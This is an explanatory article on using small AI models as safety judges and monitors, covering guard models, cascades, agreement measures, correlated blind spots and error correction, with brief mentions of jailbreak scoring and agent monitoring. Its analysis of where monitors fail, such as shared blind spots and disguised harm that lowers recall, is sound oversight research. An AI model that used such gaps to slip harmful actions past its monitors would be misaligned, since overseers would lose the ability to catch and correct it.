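# Small AI models as judges in safety oversight

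## Judge models, oversight pipelines and measures of agreement

Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems use AI models to check what those systems write and do, because people cannot review it all. Small models are attractive for this work because they are cheap enough to run on every message. But a small model may miss some harm, and it may miss the same kinds each time.

A small model can be used to pass or flag a chatbot's reply before it reaches the user. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that Meta built for this task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it involves criminal planning. Passing the reply would be a miss, and flagging the question would be a false alarm.

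### Kinds of judge

A judge is a model, together with its instructions, that gives a verdict or score on another model's input, output or actions. The definition includes the instructions because the same model can give different verdicts when they are worded differently.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that works from written instructions alone. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on labelled examples, and a guard model is a fine-tuned judge that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional safety classifier never receives the written policy and instead infers it from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. A change of policy therefore requires new training, whereas a prompted judge only needs its instructions edited.

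Many models fall between the two. Llama Guard is fine-tuned, but its input includes a list of forbidden categories and their descriptions. Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from that list during training. When they removed every category an example violated, they relabelled the example "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the rules it had been given. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are also fine-tuned, and they reason from whatever policy a developer supplies.

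"Small" means either an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) with about 14 billion parameters or fewer, or the cheapest tier of a commercial family, such as GPT-5.4 Nano. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. The 14-billion limit follows *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested 16 judges, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. Models of this size can run on a single graphics processor.

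The main reason to use small models as judges is price. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that grading one recorded coding session costs about $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash, a low-cost model, and $0.42 with Claude Opus 4.8. For a million sessions, the totals would be about $40,000 and $420,000.

### What judges do, and which errors cost most

Judge models work inside an oversight pipeline, the sequence of automatic checks and human reviews that a model's inputs, outputs or actions pass through. Which kind of error matters more depends on the judge's job and, to some extent, on what comes next in the pipeline.

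A live filter has to return its verdict while the user waits, so *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured delay and price alongside detection. A filter that catches 95% of harm but takes three seconds and costs a dollar per call is no substitute for one that catches 90% in a tenth of a second for a tenth of a cent.

Small judges are often the first stage of a cascade, in which a cheap judge checks every item and passes only some to a more expensive judge or a person. Misses do the most harm at this stage because no later stage checks what the first judge lets through. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers this way for biology and self-harm. They are set to catch nearly everything relevant, and a larger reasoning model reviews what they flag. When a small judge blocks messages by itself, false alarms on everyday subjects may do more harm than misses, because nearly all of its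 traffic is harmless.

Judges also score safety tests in which researchers attack a model with manipulated requests, known as jailbreaks. The judge counts how often the model gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that false alarms inflate the attack's success rate and misses make the model look robust. Misses are the greater danger when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, while false alarms are the worse problem when comparing attacks. For example, an attack called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If the judge's false alarm rate is one in a thousand, 10,000 harmless replies would yield about ten apparent successes.

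A third use is labelling data to train other models. According to Laddha and colleagues, the judge's price becomes a bottleneck in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on ratings of its replies, and in constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles to produce such ratings. Random errors partly cancel over many examples. The most damaging errors are blind spots, meaning kinds of harmful item that a judge regularly misses, because they do not cancel and training then rewards the replies the judge missed.

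The newest job for judge models is monitoring agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and use other software. Missing a harmful action can lead to deleted data or a leaked password. A false alarm usually does less harm. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it usually means one retry, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That monitor has two stages. Anthropic tuned the first to reduce misses and accepted more false alarms from it, because the second re-examines every flagged action and clears most of the harmless ones.

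### Two papers from 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known figure in the field, over 80% agreement between strong model judges and human preferences. The researchers had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions, then compared GPT-4's choice between pairs of answers with the votes of 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, against 50% for random choice. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice. Agreement rose from 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, so the overall figure is high partly because some comparisons were easy. GPT-4 was not a small model, the votes were about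 helpfulness, and the researchers wrote that they had largely neglected safety.

Llama Guard began the line of small guard models in December of the same year, and *Opir* (2026) credits it with pioneering the approach. Inan and colleagues trained the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and replies that Meta's safety testers had labelled. On the remaining quarter it scored about 0.95 on a measure that combines precision with the share of harm caught, where 1 is perfect. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations with a different definition of harm, it scored 0.63, ahead of OpenAI's moderation service at 0.59. Some of its successors are much smaller and were trained on far more data. *TRACE* (2026) lists a 2026 guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, with a 0.6-billion-parameter version and 2.8 million training samples.

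Later studies have put both results to harder tests. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 54 models agreed with people beyond chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges, including a later version of Llama Guard, with human verdicts on replies to jailbreaks, and found that on average they were only slightly better than a coin toss.

### Measuring a judge

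Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies are harmful. The base rate, the share of replies that are harmful before any filtering, is 5%. One judge labels every reply "safe". Another flags 80 as harmful and is right about 40 of them.

| | Labels everything "safe" | Flags 80 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 0 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
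| Miss rate | 100% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 4.2% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, although one of them is useless. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a judge passes as safe. Many papers report its complement, called recall or the detection rate, which is 80% for the second judge. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the judge's miss and false alarm rates stay the same.

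Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. Han and colleagues give the usual formula for two raters, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that labels everything "safe", chance agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. For the other judge, chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.878, and kappa is 0.072 / 0.122, or 0.59. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. By a widely used convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles several raters.

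These names can mislead because kappa also depends on the base rate. If half of the replies were harmful and the second judge kept the same miss and false alarm rates, its kappa would rise to 0.76 even though its accuracy would fall to 88%. Test sets often contain far more harm than real traffic. Waibl and colleagues built a set of content moderation prompts with 1,100 harmful items and 300 harmless ones, so a judge that flagged everything would be 79% accurate on it. They avoid this problem by reporting detection and false alarms separately.

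Agreement also depends on the number of labels. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) studied how agents react to faulty tools. A judge sorted the reactions into three classes, and its kappa against one human coder was only 0.47. When the researchers merged the classes into two, kappa rose to 0.69, with raw agreement of 85.9%. Most of the original disagreements were over whether the agent had acknowledged a problem or explained it away.

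Researchers often report rank correlation for judges that give scores instead of verdicts. It is 1 if the judge puts items in the same order as the reference does, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Apollo Research uses it for cases where a reviewer wants to find the worst 50 sessions and needs only a ranking. The company also reports the average gap between judge and reference, because the size of the scores matters if, for example, every score above 8 triggers a review. Correlation alone can make a judge look better than it is. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its ordinary correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

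Self-consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same item. It is easy to measure because it requires no reference labels, but Tiwari (2026) found in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* that judges can be almost perfectly self-consistent and still agree poorly with people.

### What researchers compare judges with

All the other measures require a reference that is treated as correct. Studies use human labels, known correct answers, a larger model's scores, or labels inherited from an existing benchmark. Only a comparison with human labels measures agreement with people, which a company needs to know before it replaces a human reviewer with a judge model.

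Answer keys suit subjects such as mathematics, but there is none for whether a message amounts to harassment. In most of the SLMJURY tests, a program checks whether a model's final answer matches the answer key. The judge is given the same key and should reach the same verdict as the program, so these tests measure how well it compares answers.

Scores from a larger model are easy to collect in bulk. In part of their study, Laddha and colleagues compared small judges with two models of 120 and 397 billion parameters. With this method, a small judge scores higher if it repeats the larger model's mistakes and lower if it avoids them. Apollo Research acknowledges the same circularity in its own work. Its reference scores came from several models that had been told which failure the researchers had planted in each session. The researchers refined the process until it matched their own view in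 99 of 100 cases that they read. That is a better safeguard than most, though 100 cases are a small share of the full set of 2,904 sessions.

Inherited labels are the hardest to interpret. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are collections of harmful requests for testing whether chatbots refuse, and some researchers reuse them to score guard models. Waibl and colleagues object that the attack prompts in such tests are often tuned to one particular chatbot, so a guard model's score partly reflects that chatbot. Their own set of replies has a milder form of the problem. One author read 200 of its 1,000 harmful pairs, and the other 800 are labelled with the category of their prompt. If one of those 800 replies is harmless, a judge that passes it is wrongly scored as having missed a harmful reply.

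Human annotators also disagree with one another. Han and colleagues had three trained annotators mark each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.80. A judge with a kappa of 0.78 on that task agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another. On a task where annotators reach 0.95 with one another, the same 0.78 would point to real errors by the judge.

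People may also change their verdicts after seeing a model's. When Zheng and colleagues showed voters a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%. Human labels depend just as much on the labelling instructions. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people marked whether a reply went along with a harmful request, even if its advice would not work. A team that counted only workable advice as harmful would get different error rates for the same judges.

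Attention may be human reviewers' weakest point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval, and only 13.6% stopped it. Approvals that people click through while doing other work are much poorer reference labels than verdicts from annotators whose only task is to read.

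## What probability theory says about imperfect judges

A judge's recall, its false alarm rate and the base rate of harm together determine what fraction of its flags are correct. When harm is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false alarm rate is low. To work out how well a chain or panel of judges performs, a developer also needs to know how often the judges err on the same items.

### Rare harm and precision

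Suppose a company runs a judge on 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The judge has 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate. It flags 900 of the harmful messages and 19,980 (2%) of the other 999,000. Its precision is 900 / 20,880, or 4.3%. A reviewer who reads the flagged messages will find about 22 false alarms for every harmful one.

On a test set in which half of the items are harmful, the same judge would look excellent.

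| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 70.3% |
| 1% | 31.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% |

The calculation is easier in odds. The odds that a flagged item is harmful equal the odds before judging multiplied by the judge's recall divided by its false alarm rate. That ratio is 45 for this judge, so odds of 1 to 999 become 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22.

When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching more harm does. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 8.3%. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Few test sets are large enough to measure a rate that low. A judge with that rate would raise an average of 0.3 false alarms on the 300 harmless prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test set.

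### Chains of judges

The company could have another judge of equal quality re-examine the flagged messages. Assume for now that the two judges' errors are independent, meaning that an error by one on a message makes an error by the other no more or less likely. The new judge confirms 810 of the 900 harmful messages and about 400 of the 19,980 harmless ones. Precision rises from 4.3% to 67%, but total misses also rise, from 100 to 190, or from 10% to 19% of all harmful messages.

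In general, a cascade that flags only what every stage flags multiplies the recalls of its stages, and it multiplies their false alarm rates too:

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

false alarm rate of the cascade = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

A third judge of the same quality would raise precision to 98.9% and the miss rate to 27%. Both figures are based on the judges making errors independently. Even if they don't, the cascade misses at least as much as the judge with the highest miss rate would alone.

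This is the reason to set a first stage to flag generously, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Suppose the first judge has 99% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and the second is the original judge. Together they miss 10.9% of the harm instead of 19%, with a precision of 31%. The second stage has to read about 100,900 messages instead of 20,900, which costs more money.

If two of the original judges worked together and a flag from either was enough, they would miss only 1% of the harmful messages, but they would also flag 39,560 harmless ones, and precision would fall to 2.4%.

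If both judges in a cascade miss exactly the same harmful messages, the second stage adds no misses and the total stays at 10%. Shared false alarms, however, lower precision. Suppose both judges tend to flag news reports about bombings, and the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 2%. Then both judges flag 1,998 harmless messages, and precision falls from 67% to 29%.

### Panels and blind spots

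A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same item. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful items and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a harmful item when all three miss it (0.2³ = 0.8%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%). The panel's miss rate is therefore 10.4%, about half that of a single judge.

Now suppose that 10% of harmful items fool all three judges, perhaps because they are in a code none of the models can read. Each judge still misses 20% overall, so it misses 11.1% of the remaining items. The majority vote misses 3.4% of those remaining items, so the panel misses 10% + 0.9 × 3.4%, or 13.1%, of all harmful items. Adding more judges reduces only the misses that the judges do not share.

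| Judges on the panel | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, 10% of harm fools every judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

No panel size brings the last column below 10%. Asking one judge the same question repeatedly is even worse, because all the answers then share that judge's blind spots.

Majority voting can also increase errors. The case for large panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that voters are independent and that each is right more often than not. If each judge misses a certain kind of harmful item 60% of the time, three independent judges miss 65% of such items by majority vote, and nine miss 73%. A panel may therefore lower the average miss rate while raising it for the items the judges are worst at catching.

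### How far real models share errors

Researchers often summarise shared errors by the correlation between two judges' errors, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. Correlated votes contain less information than their number suggests. With an average correlation of ρ, the average of n votes is as variable as the average of this many independent ones:

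effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges count as fewer than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper scored their answers on 1,000 sentence pairs against the majority view of 100 people for each pair. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

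Some of those errors are debatable. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most, where a "wrong" verdict may only mean that a judge sided with a large minority. But this does not explain most of the panel's shortfall. The panel was 72% accurate, against about 94% predicted for independent judges, and differences in difficulty explained 7% to 14% of that gap, depending on how finely Kohli divided the pairs.

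Small models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by running five open-weight models, none above 9 billion parameters, with two prompts each. Each judge picked the better of two replies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of preferences about safety, they were worth 2.9. Varying the prompt did not help on the main test set, where judges with different prompts shared errors as much as judges with the same prompt.

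Strong models share more of their errors than weaker models do. In the same study, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on the main test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies made little difference, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Strong models are not the worse choice, however, because they make far fewer errors.

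The correlation between the small models' errors and the large models' errors was only 0.07, which is encouraging for cascades in which a large model reviews a small one's flags. The correlation was low partly because the small judges erred about three times as often as the large ones. With that difference in error rates, it could not have exceeded roughly 0.5 even if the small judges had repeated every error the large ones made.

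Two earlier studies found the same trend across many more models, using exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

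*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this overlap called CAPA. It works like kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, and CAPA does not count that agreement as similarity. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each answer. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability.

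Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Similarity had a larger effect on small judges. A small judge from the same family as a company's chatbot is therefore likely to overlook some of the chatbot's characteristic mistakes.

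Exam questions are an imperfect guide to safety filtering, because two judges that wrongly pass a harmful message give the same answer by definition. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same messages. Of these results, the PKU-SafeRLHF figure comes closest to measuring that. Later sections cover audits with human labels and the measured gains from panels.

The effective number of votes is also limited as a warning sign because it doesn't measure how the errors are distributed. Hossain and colleagues reversed some reference labels to imitate a failure confined to one group of judges. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the effective number of votes increased from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the panel's majority decisions became less reliable. A developer therefore needs to examine the items that several judges miss together as well as the average correlation.

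### Correcting a measured rate of harm

Companies also use judges to estimate how much harm there is, for example to report what share of a chatbot's replies break its rules. The share that a judge flags is usually the wrong answer. If h is the true rate of harm, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

observed rate = r × h + f × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

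Suppose the judge with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate flags 2.88% of replies. The corrected rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%, so the raw rate is almost three times the corrected one. For this judge, the raw rate overstates the share of harmful replies when the true share is below one sixth, and understates it above that point.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model judges. Estimating r and f requires a calibration set, a collection of items that both people and the judge have labelled. Recall must also exceed the false alarm rate. If the two are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, and its verdicts contain no information about h.

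Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval. With n items judged, m₀ harmless calibration items and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

where p is the observed rate. Running the judge on more items shrinks only the first term. The others depend on how many items people have labelled, and when harm is rare the false alarm term dominates. With 1,000 harmless calibration items, a measured false alarm rate of 2% is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. That is useless for detecting a harm rate of 0.1%. Narrowing the uncertainty to 0.1 points would take some 75,000 harmless items.

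Published uses of the correction often rest on far fewer calibration examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the judge correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. The paper used these results to correct the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. With only three false alarms in the sample, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The paper includes this small-sample uncertainty in its confidence intervals and states that the correction assumes the same error rates throughout.

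That assumption is the main weakness of the method. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the base rate changes, because r and f describe the judge's behaviour on harmful and harmless items separately, but it does not remain valid when r or f changes. If 0.1% of replies are harmful and the false alarm rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, the corrected estimate roughly doubles, to 0.21%. If the false alarm rate falls to 1.5% instead, the estimate is negative.

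A judge's error rates can change even if the judge doesn't, because recall is an average over kinds of harm and the mix can shift. Suppose a judge catches 95% of openly harmful replies and 45% of disguised ones. If a tenth of the harm in the calibration set is disguised, recall is 90%. If users learn to disguise half of it, recall drops to 70%, and the company would estimate a true harm rate of 1% as 0.77%. It would report an improvement even though users had only become better at hiding harm. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating error rates separately for different regions of the output, which would help if the company knows which regions to separate.

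Comparisons between two chatbots go wrong more easily. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large, as the judge, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded the true difference.

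The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its recall minus its false alarm rate for recognising correct answers was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Because the formula divides by this difference, any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect on the result when the difference is small. Fiedler recommends measuring the difference separately for each model before trusting a comparison. That is sensible, although it requires much of the labelling that a shared correction was supposed to save.

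### How many human labels a judge can save

A company that labels a random sample of current traffic can more safely take the judge's average over all the traffic and add the average difference on the sample, human verdict minus judge verdict. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. It doesn't assume that old error rates still hold, because the sample is new each time. The question is how much smaller the sample can be than if people worked without the judge.

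Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved an upper limit for yes-or-no verdicts. If c is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, then no unbiased method can make a random sample of labels worth more than

1 / (1 − c²)

times its size, however many items the judge reads. They then showed that c² is at most one half when the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model gets its own task right. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of labels. The result requires agreement of at least 50%.

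Dorner and colleagues mainly had in mind new models that are more capable than their judges, but their proof also covers safety tests. In these tests, a model's score is the share of its replies that are safe, and the condition is easy to meet. The judge with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate disagrees with people on about 2% of items. Once a chatbot gives harmful replies less often than that, the limit of two applies, even if the replies are easy to judge.

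The actual saving may be much smaller. Under the formula, this judge can make each label worth up to 4.5 labels when half of the replies are harmful, but only 1.4 when 1% are harmful and 1.04 when 0.1% are. At that lowest rate, the judge saves about 4% of the labelling. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

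A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can still misstate a model's score by 5 percentage points in either direction. If it overstates the weaker model's score and understates the stronger one's, it can reverse the order of two models that are almost 10 points apart.

Reusing an old calibration set can be worse than having no judge. Lee and colleagues compared their correction with having humans label the same number of test items and counting the results. If a judge's recall equals its accuracy on harmless items, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can ever be more precise than counting. The correction does best when harm is common. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this threshold, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. For the judge in the running example, at 1% harm, the corrected estimate has 2.6 times the variance of a plain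 count of the labelled sample. The correction is useful mainly when one calibration set can be used for many measurements.

The judge is better used here to choose which messages people label. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies to labels on a random sample, and they acknowledge that other sampling methods may do better. In the example of 1,000,000 messages with 1,000 harmful ones, people could label separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged messages. If about 30% of their labels go to the 2% of messages that the judge flagged, each label is about as informative as five from a simple random sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the 100 harmful messages among the 979,120 that the judge passed.

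### Letting a judge abstain

A judge doesn't have to decide every item. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade in which a cheap judge decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. If the last judge is not confident either, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take over. Unlike the cascades above, this one lets the cheap judge decide an item either way. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people on the items the system decides. The method then guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that true agreement meets the target.

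For a single judge, the procedure begins with a calibration set of human verdicts, usually 500 in the tests. It starts at a very strict confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above the threshold and computes the highest true disagreement rate compatible with that count. Suppose the judge keeps 300 items and disagrees with people on 18, or 6%. At 90% confidence, the highest compatible rate is about 8%, so the threshold passes if up to 10% disagreement is allowed. The procedure stops at the last threshold before this rate first exceeds the target. A similar calculation sets the thresholds for a whole cascade.

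The margin for chance is essential. Jung and colleagues also tried the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set, with no margin. With GPT-4 as the judge, that threshold met the target in only about half of 1,000 random splits of the data. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 85%, their own cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met it in 91% of the splits. The cascade decided 63% of the items, and GPT-4 handled less than a fifth of those. When GPT-4 decided every item alone, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

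The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the judge abstain on nearly everything. Mistral-7B was badly overconfident when the researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its own verdict. When they instead prompted it five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the answers, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 8.

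For safety filtering, a useful guarantee would have to limit the judge's miss rate. Agreement is the wrong thing to guarantee, because when harm is rare, a judge that passes everything would meet almost any agreement target. Measuring the miss rate requires harmful calibration items. To establish with 90% confidence that a judge misses less than 1% of harm, a company would need to test it on about 230 harmful items and find no misses. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, the company would have to label about 230,000 randomly sampled messages to find that many. It could collect harmful examples elsewhere, but they might not resemble the harm in its own traffic.

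The proof assumes that the calibration items and the items in use are random draws from the same source. Otherwise, the promised level of agreement isn't guaranteed. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on replies from some chatbots and testing on replies from others, and the target still held more than 90% of the time. Those were ordinary replies to ordinary users, whereas an attacker looks for messages that the judge will pass with high confidence. Abstention doesn't protect against these messages because the judge doesn't escalate them. To notice such a change in traffic, a company has to keep having people review a random sample of current messages, including those the judge rated with high confidence.

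## Experiments on model size

A company can usually get a more accurate judge by using a larger model, but it then pays more for every message. The gain in accuracy depends on what the judge has to decide. Small models are nearly as accurate as the largest ones when they can compare an answer with a correct one. They fall further behind when they rate writing or decide borderline cases, and on some questions even the largest models do little better than guessing.

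### Checking answers against a key

In SLMJury, Laddha and colleagues mostly tested the easiest of these tasks, in which a judge receives a question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model was right. They tested 16 open-weight judges from four families: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4. The questions came from eight collections, three in mathematics, two in science and three in what the paper calls general reasoning, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Two other models, one strong and one weaker, wrote the answers that the judges assessed.

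Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. It had only ten tokens (words or parts of words) in one setting, enough for a one-word verdict, and could reason for up to 8,192 tokens first in the other. A program with the same answer key supplied the reference verdicts.

| Judge | Parameters | Ten-token verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |
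| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Most of the gain from size comes below 4 billion parameters. In the Qwen 3 family, ten-token accuracy rose from 67.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 84.1% at 1.7 billion and 87.6% at 4 billion, but only to 89.5% at 14 billion. Above 4 billion, model family matters at least as much as size. Phi-4-mini did better than Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are about twice as large.

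These percentages make the judges look better than they are, because the models that answered the questions were usually right. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the two models answered 95.5% and 82.5% of questions correctly. A judge that called every answer correct would have scored 89%. Phi-4 scored 98.5%, a real improvement. Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.5% with ten tokens, so it must have failed to accept most of the correct answers.

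The tests may also partly explain why scores level off above 4 billion parameters. In HellaSwag, one of the general collections, the task is to choose the ending that best continues a short text. Six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on it after reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions require. But the judges had the correct ending in front of them, and it would be odd for a lack of common sense to leave such different models within half a point of each other. The program may instead have misread some answers and marked judges wrong when they had read them correctly. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge such mistakes only for a small fraction of problems with unusual mathematical notation. If the mistakes are common elsewhere, the larger judges are better than their scores suggest, and these tests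 cannot show how much the extra size helps.

Results like these do not apply directly to judging harm, where the judge has no reference answer to compare against. Laddha and colleagues call judging without a reference "a distinct, harder task" and leave it to future work.

A reference answer still helps small judges greatly when people supply the labels, though size matters more than in SLMJury. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges, including open-weight models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and also gave them a correct answer to compare with. The judges gave each response no credit, half credit or full credit. Qwen3-4B reached a kappa of 0.75 with the annotators, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for the chat version of GPT-5. The annotators' own average was 0.80.

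Within the Llama family, kappa rose from almost zero at 1 billion parameters to 0.63 at 3 billion, 0.73 at 8 billion and 0.80 at 70 billion. The 405-billion-parameter version did no better, at 0.79. Kappa for Google's Gemma 3 models rose from 0.69 at 12 billion parameters to 0.81 at 27 billion. Size was a poor predictor of kappa across families. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.53, far below the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B.

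Han and colleagues also asked which judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. Half of the 54 judges did, but only two of those were small: Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family. Qwen3-4B narrowly missed the cut-off. The cut-off depends on how much agreement varied among the three pairs of annotators, and three pairs are too few to measure that variation well. The kappas are more informative, and they show a modest gap between the best small judges and the best large ones.

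### Quick verdicts and reasoned verdicts

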